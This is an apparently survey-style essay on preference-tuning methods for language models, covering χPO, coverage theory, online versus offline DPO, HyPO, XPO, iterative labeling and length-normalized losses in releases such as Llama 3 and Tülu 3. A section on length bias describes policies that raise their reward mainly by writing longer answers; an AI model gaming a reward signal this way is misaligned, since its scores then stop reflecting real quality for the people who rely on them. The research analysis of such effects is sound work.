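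Theorists distinguish two kinds of guarantee about the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy. Under single-policy coverage, that number depends only on the good policy's own coverage coefficient. Under all-policy coverage, it depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent, which is enormous for a language model. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier analyses, place offline DPO in the all-policy group. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy away from poorly covered responses.

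Their remedy is to penalize the chi-squared divergence, which equals $(C^\pi - 1)/2$ and so limits the coverage coefficient directly. With this penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and then the algebra behind DPO fails. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL penalty back, with any positive weight. The resulting method, χPO, is DPO with a different link function, the function that converts probability ratios into rewards. Where DPO uses $\log z$ for the ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses

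$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

To give one response a reward $g$ higher than that of a response whose ratio is 1, DPO has to raise the first response's ratio to $e^{g/\beta}$, while the new link needs a ratio of only about $g/\beta$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor. χPO also clips the difference between the two rewards in each pair.

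The main theorem covers policies trained on $n$ comparisons with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and true rewards between 0 and $R$. It assumes that the set of policies $\Pi$ that the network can represent includes the optimal one, that the rewards implied by these policies differ by at most $V_{\max}$, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. With a suitable $\beta$, the learned policy then falls short of any chosen policy $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

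$$V_{\max}\, e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The theorem shows how the error scales with coverage, but the factor $e^{2R}$ makes the bound too loose for estimating the error's size or planning a dataset. If rewards range from 0 to 5, so that the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time, the factor is about 22,000. Compensating for it would take almost 500 million times as many comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier work has it too. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of the unknown policy $\pi^*$, and they do not know how to choose $\beta$ from data.

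The evidence on χPO's influence is thin. Builders could try it by changing one line of code. Huang and colleagues compared it with DPO on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. On present evidence, no builder has trained a released model with it, so its provisional grade is "no trace".

### How the assumptions compare with practice

The Bradley-Terry model is the most visible of several assumptions these results share, though IPO does not need it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes two ways in which people violate the model. A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons, and different people want different things. The survey cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal how many kinds of labeler there are or what each kind prefers. A builder who pools the labels gets a single score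 that may match nobody's preferences.

Nash learning is an attempt to train without a reward. Rémi Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies and look for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by the same margin. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward, so a policy that always answers A scores as well as any other, even though people prefer C to A. The Nash solution gives each answer a third of the time. Self-play methods look for such a solution by having the policy compete with its own outputs, which again requires the sampling that DPO had removed.

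Learning from more general preferences also requires data with broader coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that without the Bradley-Terry model, no method can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage alone. Nash learning's influence on laboratories is as hard to document as χPO's, and it gets the same provisional grade.

Realizability is a less visible assumption. It means that the network can represent the correct answer, whether that is the true reward or the optimal policy. The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same solution depends on it. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens without it when data are unlimited and training is exact:

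| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Either can win |

In the second case, sampling fresh responses does not always correct DPO's shortcomings. In the fourth case, if the two networks can represent the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

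Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to lack the capacity its task requires. A DPO policy has to encode, at every token, how promising each continuation is, which depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities, while a reward model only has to score a finished response. This would help explain why OpenAI could train a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

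They tested the second and third cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF did better with the weak policy and DPO did better with the weak reward model, in experiments repeated with three random seeds. These experiments test the mechanism directly, though on a very small model.

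The paper's second result concerns limited data. In a constructed task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token, a reward model can use this simplicity to reach an error of about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because its policy has to learn a target in which all the features matter. Ignoring constants, the first expression is smaller only when $n$ is below $d^2/(k \log d)$. With 4,096 features of which 10 matter, that is about 200,000 comparisons. The proof therefore shows an advantage for reward models on small and medium datasets, but does not show which method is better on larger ones.

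*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes the same problem in geometric terms. A policy network can express only some reward functions. DPO in effect picks the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. With enough data, the weights don't matter if the network can express the true reward. Otherwise, changing which pairs people label can change the policy that DPO finds.

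Most of the theory also treats a prompt and its response as a single decision. This is reasonable for a summary, but in a conversation an answer affects what the user asks next, and a model that runs programs has to react to their output. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to sequences of decisions, with labelers comparing whole sequences, though they still assume a linear reward.

The last shared assumption is that training finds the exact optimum. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF can have different solutions when anything limits the search, including early stopping, weight decay and a fixed number of small steps. In a simulation with three responses, the two methods reached the same solution until the team added the same weight-decay penalty to both, and their solutions differed more as the penalty grew. Tülu 2's three passes at a tiny learning rate also limit the search,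 so the settings that made DPO work in practice remove the guarantee that it solves the RLHF problem.

Newer theory relaxes some assumptions by tightening others. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work for treating policy training as exact and for requiring coverage that high-dimensional data rarely provide (*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*). They analyze gradient steps instead, but they assume that the reward is linear and already known, and that features are linearly independent across the possible responses to a prompt. A prompt therefore can't have more possible responses than there are features, which for text is a much stronger restriction than any it replaces. Their bound for stochastic gradient training includes a term that shrinks with the eighth root of the number of steps, so halving that term takes 256 times as many steps.

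### Explanation as a goal

Theorists can reply that their work shouldn't be judged by whether engineers adopt it. Zhu and colleagues aimed to justify the success of InstructGPT, and Shi and colleagues aimed to explain why RLHF often beats DPO. An explanation can be correct and useful even if no engineer changes any code because of it, and simplified assumptions are normal in such work. This research continues, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is a recent example.

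This defense is reasonable, but it means the theory should be tested differently, by whether it makes predictions that could have failed. The theory passes this test in the frozen-layer experiments. Shi and colleagues also cite larger published studies as support, including the original DPO experiments, where DPO beat PPO with what they consider a weak reward model, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where PPO won with a good one. These studies are weaker support because their results were already known and because the theory allows either method to win when neither network is adequate.

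*Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes the more basic objection that most guarantees are circular as a justification of RLHF. They show that a method approaches the best solution of the KL-regularized objective, but give no independent reason to want that solution. The paper instead starts from an ideal language model and assumes that people tend to prefer responses to which this model assigns higher probability. From this it derives an objective close to RLHF's and gives a better guarantee for it than for an objective close to DPO's. The conclusion depends on this assumption about people, which includes Bradley-Terry and so is at least as strong.

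Hu and colleagues question whether a loss's success supports its derivation. They rederive the DPO loss by treating yes-or-no preferences as Gaussian measurements, an assumption known to be unrealistic. They argue that a loss can work well for reasons unrelated to the argument that produced it. If so, the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 is good evidence for the DPO loss but weak evidence for the theory behind it.

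The defense that a theory is meant to explain does not apply to χPO, because Huang and colleagues present it as a practical, general-purpose algorithm. Whether model builders use it is therefore a fair measure of its success.

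## Training on the model's own fresh outputs, 2024 to 2025

χPO tries to get more out of a fixed set of comparisons by making the policy more cautious. The alternative is to generate new responses with the model in training, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done for years. In 2024, several groups of theorists worked out why this should help, while other researchers tested how much it did.

### Two policies with the same DPO loss

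Suppose that the reference model answers a prompt with A 45% of the time, B 45% of the time and C 10% of the time. Labelers compare only A with B, and they prefer A 75% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy makes A three times as likely as B. Two very different policies do this:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
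| Close policy | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Distant policy | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1.77 |

The loss does not distinguish between the two policies. Sampling reveals the difference immediately, because nine out of ten responses from the distant policy are C. The training code can calculate, without new labels, that these responses are nine times as likely as they were under the reference model.

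But samples without labels can't show that the distant policy is wrong. It would be optimal if people preferred C to A 98% of the time, while the close policy would be optimal if the rate were 40%. Ten comparisons of C with A would almost certainly show which is the case. Fresh responses are therefore useful for measuring drift and for finding out what still needs a label, and the theories of 2024 differ in which of these uses they rely on.

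### Why DPO needs better coverage than RLHF

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyzes drift. It compares DPO with a form of RLHF in which the reward model trains once on a fixed dataset and only the policy's responses are fresh, so both methods learn from the same labels.

Their strongest condition, global coverage, says that for every policy $\pi$

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

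A policy may put all its probability on one response, so the reference model has to give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Even for the short continuations in Ziegler's style experiments, $C_{\text{glo}}$ would have to be at least $10^{113}$.

Suppose that the rewards implied by a DPO policy have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. Under global coverage, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without global coverage, there is no guarantee. The proof uses three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. If DPO underestimates the rewards of the other two by 0.01, with $\beta = 1$, their probabilities add up to 0.99. The remaining 1% goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

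RLHF avoids this failure if the reward model's outputs stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then at most $2R'/\beta$, so the reference model only has to cover policies within that divergence. The resulting bound has the same form as DPO's, with a smaller coverage constant.

The separation depends heavily on the limit on rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also fails on the three-response example if the reward model can output arbitrarily large numbers. They justify the limit by noting that engineers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implied reward is a log-ratio with no natural limit. They also concede that a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make some responses exponentially more likely than before, so they must assume that the smaller constant is reasonably small. A real language model gives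 every response some positive probability, so the divergence is never infinite, but it can be large enough to matter.

The proposed remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples. At each step, the policy generates responses to some prompts, and the training code compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to those responses. Nobody labels the responses. In the three-response example, HyPO would pick the close policy.

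Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge and three random seeds:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO penalizes KL divergence directly, so the fall in divergence is unsurprising. The higher win rates are better evidence that uncontrolled drift had been harming the summaries, although HyPO still did worse than published PPO results. For general chat, the team trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value function, but it has to generate text during training,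 a step that DPO had removed.

### Asking for new labels in rounds

Xiong and colleagues also let the learner request new labels. In each round, two policies each answer a batch of prompts, labelers choose between the answers, and the learner refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The first policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective under the current fitted reward.

If an earlier dataset already covers the best responses well, the reference model can serve as the second policy. Otherwise, the second policy should give answers that differ from the first policy's in ways the reward model is most uncertain about. A constraint keeps it close enough to the first policy that the information gained justifies the extra KL divergence.

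With this second kind of policy, the method needs no initial dataset. The theorem assumes a Bradley-Terry model and a reward that is linear in $d$ known features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, spread over about $d \log d$ rounds. With 4,096 features, that is roughly 34,000 rounds, which would take about 650 years at Anthropic's pace of one model update per week. The theorem supports the general idea of learning in rounds, but engineers can't use it to decide how many rounds to run.

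They also cannot compute the second policy exactly, because there is no exact formula for a neural network's uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes and find several already in use. Anthropic had compared answers from models saved at different points in training, and Meta had also varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Meta had combined about 1.5 million existing comparisons with 1.4 million new ones, and Xiong and colleagues cite those quantities to argue that their setting is realistic.

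Their main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. Offline DPO trained on 77,000 comparisons. The iterative version started with 25,000 and added 52,000 over three rounds, so both used the same total number of labels. The iterative version reached an average reward of 2.67, against 2.15 for offline DPO. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 chose the iterative model's response for 42, the offline model's for 13 and neither for 45. The team had used the reward model to pick the best offline DPO checkpoint, which made the baseline stronger.

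Another method in the same experiment used no new labels. It fitted a reward model to the original 77,000 comparisons, used that model to select among the policy's own samples, and ran DPO on the result. Sampling directly from the optimal policy this way is slow, because with $\beta = 0.1$ and a typical response one point below the best, only about 1 sample in 22,000 is accepted. The method therefore approached the target in several smaller steps, and the final policy reached an average reward of 2.59. In this one small experiment, fresh samples alone gave about 85% of the improvement over offline DPO.

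### Bonuses for unfamiliar responses

Sampling from the policy doesn't help if the policy almost never produces the best response. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a prompt with two possible responses. If the reference model rarely gives the better one, online DPO can remain at least 1/8 short of the best objective value for up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons. That is only six comparisons at $\beta = 0.05$, but about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. So the problem is serious mainly when $\beta$ is small, which is the setting developers use when they want the policy to move far from the reference model.

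Xie and colleagues call ordinary sampling passive exploration. Their method, XPO, adds a bonus that makes the policy try unfamiliar responses deliberately. In each round, the current policy and the reference model each answer a prompt, and a labeler compares the answers. The next policy minimizes

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\pi(y_w) - \ell_\pi(y_l)]\big)$$

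where $\tilde y_i$ are the reference model's answers, $\ell_\pi$ is the policy's log-ratio, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The second sum is the DPO loss. The first lowers the probability of typical reference answers and so frees probability for others.

In the three-response example, the average of $\log \pi$ over the reference model's answers is −1.08 for the close policy and −2.84 for the distant one. XPO favors a lower average, so it selects the distant policy, while HyPO selects the close one. XPO's choice is reasonable if a labeler is about to judge C, because the new comparisons will show whether C is good and correct the policy if it isn't. HyPO gets no new labels, so a mistaken move toward C would go uncorrected.

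XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible dataset could cover the policies, rather than how well the reference model's responses do. With two possible responses, coverability is at most 2, however rarely the reference model gives the better one. This is a theoretical improvement, but the bound still contains the factor $e^{2R}$ that makes χPO's bound so loose. It also assumes that the log-ratios are bounded and that the loss, which is hard to minimize, is minimized exactly.

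The experiment compared XPO with iterative DPO over three rounds, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. XPO was slightly behind after the first round on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks judged by a model, but finished ahead on both. It scored 29.4% against 27.3% on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, and 27.2% against 24.9% on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move such scores by 3 or 4 points, which is more than these differences.

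The XPO paper also compares its model with one from a public iterative-DPO pipeline by Dong, Xiong and colleagues, who generated eight answers per prompt and trained on the best and worst. Their model scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, using four times as many generated answers as XPO. If generating text takes little compute, a developer can get some of the benefit of exploration by sampling more answers, without an exploration bonus.

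### Testing why online training wins

The best controlled comparison is Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). It used four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large model replaced human judges. This 11-billion-parameter "golden" model labeled the pairs and evaluated the trained policies. Most of the policies and learned preference models had 770 million parameters.

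The team used the IPO loss for both kinds of training so that only the source of the responses differed. The offline policy trained directly on the labeled pairs, while the online policy trained on its own fresh responses, with winners chosen by a preference model fitted to the same pairs. The team tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline method but only one configuration for the online method.

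At a given KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were better on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. This is surprising because an online learner in most reinforcement learning receives new information from its environment, while every label here came ultimately from the same fixed pairs. The preference model could also have been wrong about the new responses.

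Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save all the online data, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on open-ended chat |
| Offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Low win rates |
| Offline policies judge pairs badly | Compare accuracy at judging with quality of responses | Little relation between them |
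| Losses that contrast two responses are at fault | Train only on the winning response | The gap remained on most datasets |
| The policies are too small | Use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

In the first test, training on the saved data in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm, but shuffling them completely did. The order matters because early responses come from a weak policy and later ones from a stronger one, so the data at each stage match what the model produces at that point.

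In the third test, offline policies picked the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the original pairs, while online policies did no better than chance. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. DPO and IPO train a policy to tell good responses from bad ones, and these results suggest that improving at this doesn't reliably make the policy write better responses.

This experiment is compatible with the coverage theorem of Song and colleagues, which claims that a policy needs to check its own samples, even though offline training did badly on a shuffled dataset containing every response from the online run. Because those responses came from a different policy's training run, the offline policy could still have drifted toward responses that were in neither policy's data, and nothing in its training would have penalized this. The result does rule out the simple idea that more varied data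 are enough.

When trained on data from the strong online policy, the offline policy ended up far worse than that policy, although the standard derivation implies that offline training should improve on whatever policy produced the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails here because it assumes every response has some chance of appearing in the dataset. For the larger policies, shuffled online data closed more of the gap on two of the three datasets, while results on the third, open-ended chat, were less clear. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap at the scale of commercial models than it did in the main experiments.

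The most useful finding was that offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs of strong responses unlike the starting model's own helped less, even when they differed greatly in quality. This suggests a compromise that needs few resources, in which developers generate a batch of responses with the current model, label it, train on it and repeat. Tang and colleagues say that offline training with regularly updated data is effectively online.

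### Evidence from other comparisons

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a similar three-response example, in which a policy can minimize the DPO loss while favoring a response that the reference model never produces. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out. Song and colleagues consider the example too easy because it assumes that labelers always agree, which would require infinitely large differences in reward. The paper also found that PPO performed better than DPO in practice. Much of the work went into improving the PPO implementation, so the result reflects engineering as well as fresh data.

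*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a smaller difference. Switching a 13-billion-parameter model from DPO to PPO with the same preference data gained 1.2 points, according to Lambert's summary in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. Lambert had heard privately that PPO beat DPO by well over 5% on average in industry, but he didn't know which tests those claims were based on.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) examined when sampling is worthwhile. It favors combining fresh samples with a loss that contrasts good and bad responses. Tang and colleagues point to one of its exceptions, where online training had no clear advantage because the fixed dataset already represented the highest-reward responses well. This agrees with the coverage theory, which predicts a benefit only when the fixed data miss something important.

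Guo and colleagues made online training cheaper in 2024 by replacing human labelers with a language model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes their method, which samples two responses from the current policy at each step, uses another model to pick the better one, and updates the policy immediately. It works with the DPO loss, the IPO loss and others. The quality of the trained policy then depends on the judge model, whose mistakes and biases enter the training data at every step.

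A year later, Meta researchers compared offline, semi-online and fully online training in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). In semi-online training, the model that generates responses is updated only periodically, so it lags behind the policy being trained. On both math and general instructions, semi-online DPO performed about as well as fully online DPO and GRPO, and all of them clearly beat offline DPO. Slightly outdated samples were good enough, as the lightly shuffled data had been in DeepMind's experiment. This can make training cheaper, because engineers can generate responses in large batches instead of synchronizing generation with every update.

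### Sampling in released models

Open-model builders saw less benefit at first. In mid-2024, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that everyone was recommending variants of online DPO, but that this had not led to "meaningfully better models." Prominent people in the field told him that the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF were largely broken. If so, poor software held open builders back more than the lack of a theoretical reason to train on fresh samples.

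Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024, describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared new responses, and engineers fine-tuned the model on selected answers and then applied DPO. For DPO they mainly used the latest comparisons, collected with the best models from earlier rounds, to keep the data close to what the model being trained produced. Meta also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computing power and did better on instruction-following tests.

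The papers by Tang and colleagues and Song and colleagues appeared in May and June 2024. Llama 3's six rounds of human labeling must have started earlier, and Meta had already trained Llama 2 in rounds in 2023. Llama 3 is therefore a documented case of Meta adopting the DPO loss while keeping a sampling schedule it already used.

The Allen Institute for AI, an open developer, tested this directly with Tülu 3, released in November 2024. The team combined preference pairs containing its own model's responses with pairs made from other models' responses, and got better average results after DPO than with the other models' responses alone. This agrees with the theory, but the team could have found it just by trying both datasets, so it counts as a convergent choice. Fresh samples are not indispensable, since Olmo 3, a later model from the same institute, learned from pairs written by other models.

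According to its December 2024 report, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 team first ran DPO on pairs sampled from its own fine-tuned model, then used GRPO with a reward model to train on continually fresh responses. For Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta put online reinforcement learning between a light round of fine-tuning and a light round of DPO. It also used the current model to remove prompts that had become too easy. By then, offline DPO was only one stage in these recipes, and most of them included some data generated by the model being trained.

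The theory of online data mostly explains this practice after the fact. Xiong and colleagues cite the weekly updates at Anthropic and the rounds at Meta as the motivation for their setting, so the clearest documented influence is that of the laboratories on the theorists. Xiong and colleagues may have helped make iterative DPO a standard recipe among academics, especially through the public pipeline that several of them worked on. But they list two concurrent versions, one from the company Snorkel AI and one in which the language model judges its own responses, so several groups had the idea at about the same time, and they didn't need a theorem to reach it. Meta's 2025 comparison cites the paper by Xiong and colleagues, so researchers there knew of it, but the citation doesn't show that the paper changed how Meta trains its released models.

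A theorem recommends exploration bonuses, which laboratories were not already using. The published recipes for Llama 3, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 4 describe various ways of sampling and selecting responses, but none describes a bonus like XPO's. Four recipes can't establish that no builder uses one, but they show that builders have obtained competitive models with passive sampling. The small, noisy gains in XPO's own experiment also gave builders little reason to add a bonus.

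## Changes to the loss for length and for falling probabilities, 2023 to 2025

Developers did not use exploration bonuses, but they did change DPO's loss to fix two faults in the models it produced. Preference-trained models wrote much longer answers than those in their training data, and DPO often lowered the probability of the preferred responses themselves. Researchers found both faults through experiments and worked out most of the mathematics later.

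### How much of RLHF's gain was length

Several teams had reported that answers grew longer after RLHF, and had mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain the added length explained. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with machine-made preferences (RLCD). They then grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after PPO within each range. Gains within a range, which have little to do with length, made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

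The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length and peaked at a chosen target. Language models acting as judges compared the results with the starting model's answers:

| Dataset | PPO with the reward model | PPO with the length formula | Longest of 8 samples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

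Such judges may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer on average than the answers from the length formula, but it won only about half the time. The formula also worked less well without the KL penalty, when its answers won 53% of the time on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to add description to lengthen its answers.

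Strengthening the KL penalty, adding a length penalty and removing long outputs all failed to bring answers back to their original length, and the model stopped learning in some of these runs. The main cause was the reward model. Balancing the WebGPT data by length eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so it had apparently learned little except to prefer longer answers.

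### A length penalty inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so remedies designed for reward models do not carry over directly. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO also greatly amplifies small length biases in its training data. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on these data with DPO wrote answers about twice as long. Lower values of $\beta$ made the answers longer still.

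Park and colleagues subtracted a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the KL-regularized objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. With $\ell_\theta$ as the log-ratio of policy to reference model and $|y|$ as the number of tokens, the loss becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser and $\alpha = 0.01$, the added term is 1, which alone gives a predicted 73% chance that labelers prefer the winner. Because length already accounts for much of the label, the policy learns less from the pair. If the winner is shorter, the term is negative and the policy learns more.

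An experiment showed that DPO makes answers too long, and the length penalty that corrects this was derived from DPO's own algebra. The penalty shortened answers without significantly changing win rates. A high $\beta$ also shortens answers, but it keeps the policy close to the reference model in every other respect. Models with the length penalty had win rates almost 20% higher for dialogue and almost 15% higher for summaries than high-$\beta$ models that wrote answers of the same length, as judged by GPT-4.

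### SimPO and the average log-probability

Two months later, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a simpler loss without deriving it from the RLHF objective. They start from a mismatch. DPO trains the policy's log-ratio to the reference model, but there is no reference model when the policy writes an answer. What guides generation is roughly the average log-probability per token. Among the training pairs that DPO ranked correctly by its own reward, almost half had a loser with a higher average log-probability than the winner. SimPO trains on that average. With $a_\theta(y)$ as the policy's average log-probability per token for a response $y$, the loss is

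$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is there to push the preferred response's score above the rejected one's by more than a trivial amount. The loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, but Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed fairly close. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of the models. They concede that the method needs more rigorous theoretical analysis and that developers have to set $\gamma$ by hand.

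They also tested each component. In July 2024, after other researchers asked, they tried dividing DPO's log-ratios by length. The first column below is for a Mistral model trained on public demonstrations and then on UltraFeedback's ready-made pairs. The second is for Mistral's instruction-tuned model, trained on pairs of its own responses. The scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

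| Loss | Ready-made pairs | Pairs of its own responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO, divided by length | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without division by length, SimPO produced long, repetitive text. Adding the division to DPO helped in the first setting and hurt in the second. Meng and colleagues point out that the second dataset had little length bias to correct, because its winners and losers were similar in length. Dividing by length does not keep answers short. In the first setting, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's.

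### Length-normalized DPO in Tülu 3 and LFM2

The version that open builders took up keeps DPO's reference model and averages the log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\ell_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\ell_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)\right]$$

Suppose the winner has 400 tokens and the loser has 100, and an update raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, which increases each token's probability by about 1%.

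| | Winner, 400 tokens | Loser, 100 tokens | Winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratio (DPO) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Average log-ratio (length-normalized) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, this gives the winner a reward margin of 0.3 under DPO, which predicts that labelers prefer it 57% of the time. The loss has fallen even though the policy has learned nothing about what makes the winner better. The same update does not reduce the length-normalized loss.

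Averages are much smaller than sums, so $\beta$ has to be larger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts the ordinary coefficient to this larger $\beta$ by multiplying it by a typical response length. For example, a coefficient of 0.05 and a median length of 364.5 tokens give a $\beta$ of about 18.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, compared the available methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early version of their 8-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over the team's development benchmarks:

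| Method | Number of runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

The team chose length-normalized DPO because it was the only method that improved on the starting model. But its score of 57.3 was the best of six runs, four of which scored no higher than the starting model. Another run with the same settings as the best one, but three passes through the data instead of one, scored 53.4. The only run of ordinary DPO also made three passes, with a $\beta$ of 0.1. For responses of 300 tokens, the best run's coefficient of 5 corresponds to a $\beta$ of only about 0.017 in ordinary DPO. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of dividing by length from the effects of shorter training and a weaker constraint on how far the policy moves from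 the reference model.

It was still a reasonable basis for a decision. In a later test on Tülu 3's own preference data, PPO came close to DPO's score but took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. The released 8- and 70-billion-parameter models were both trained with length-normalized DPO.

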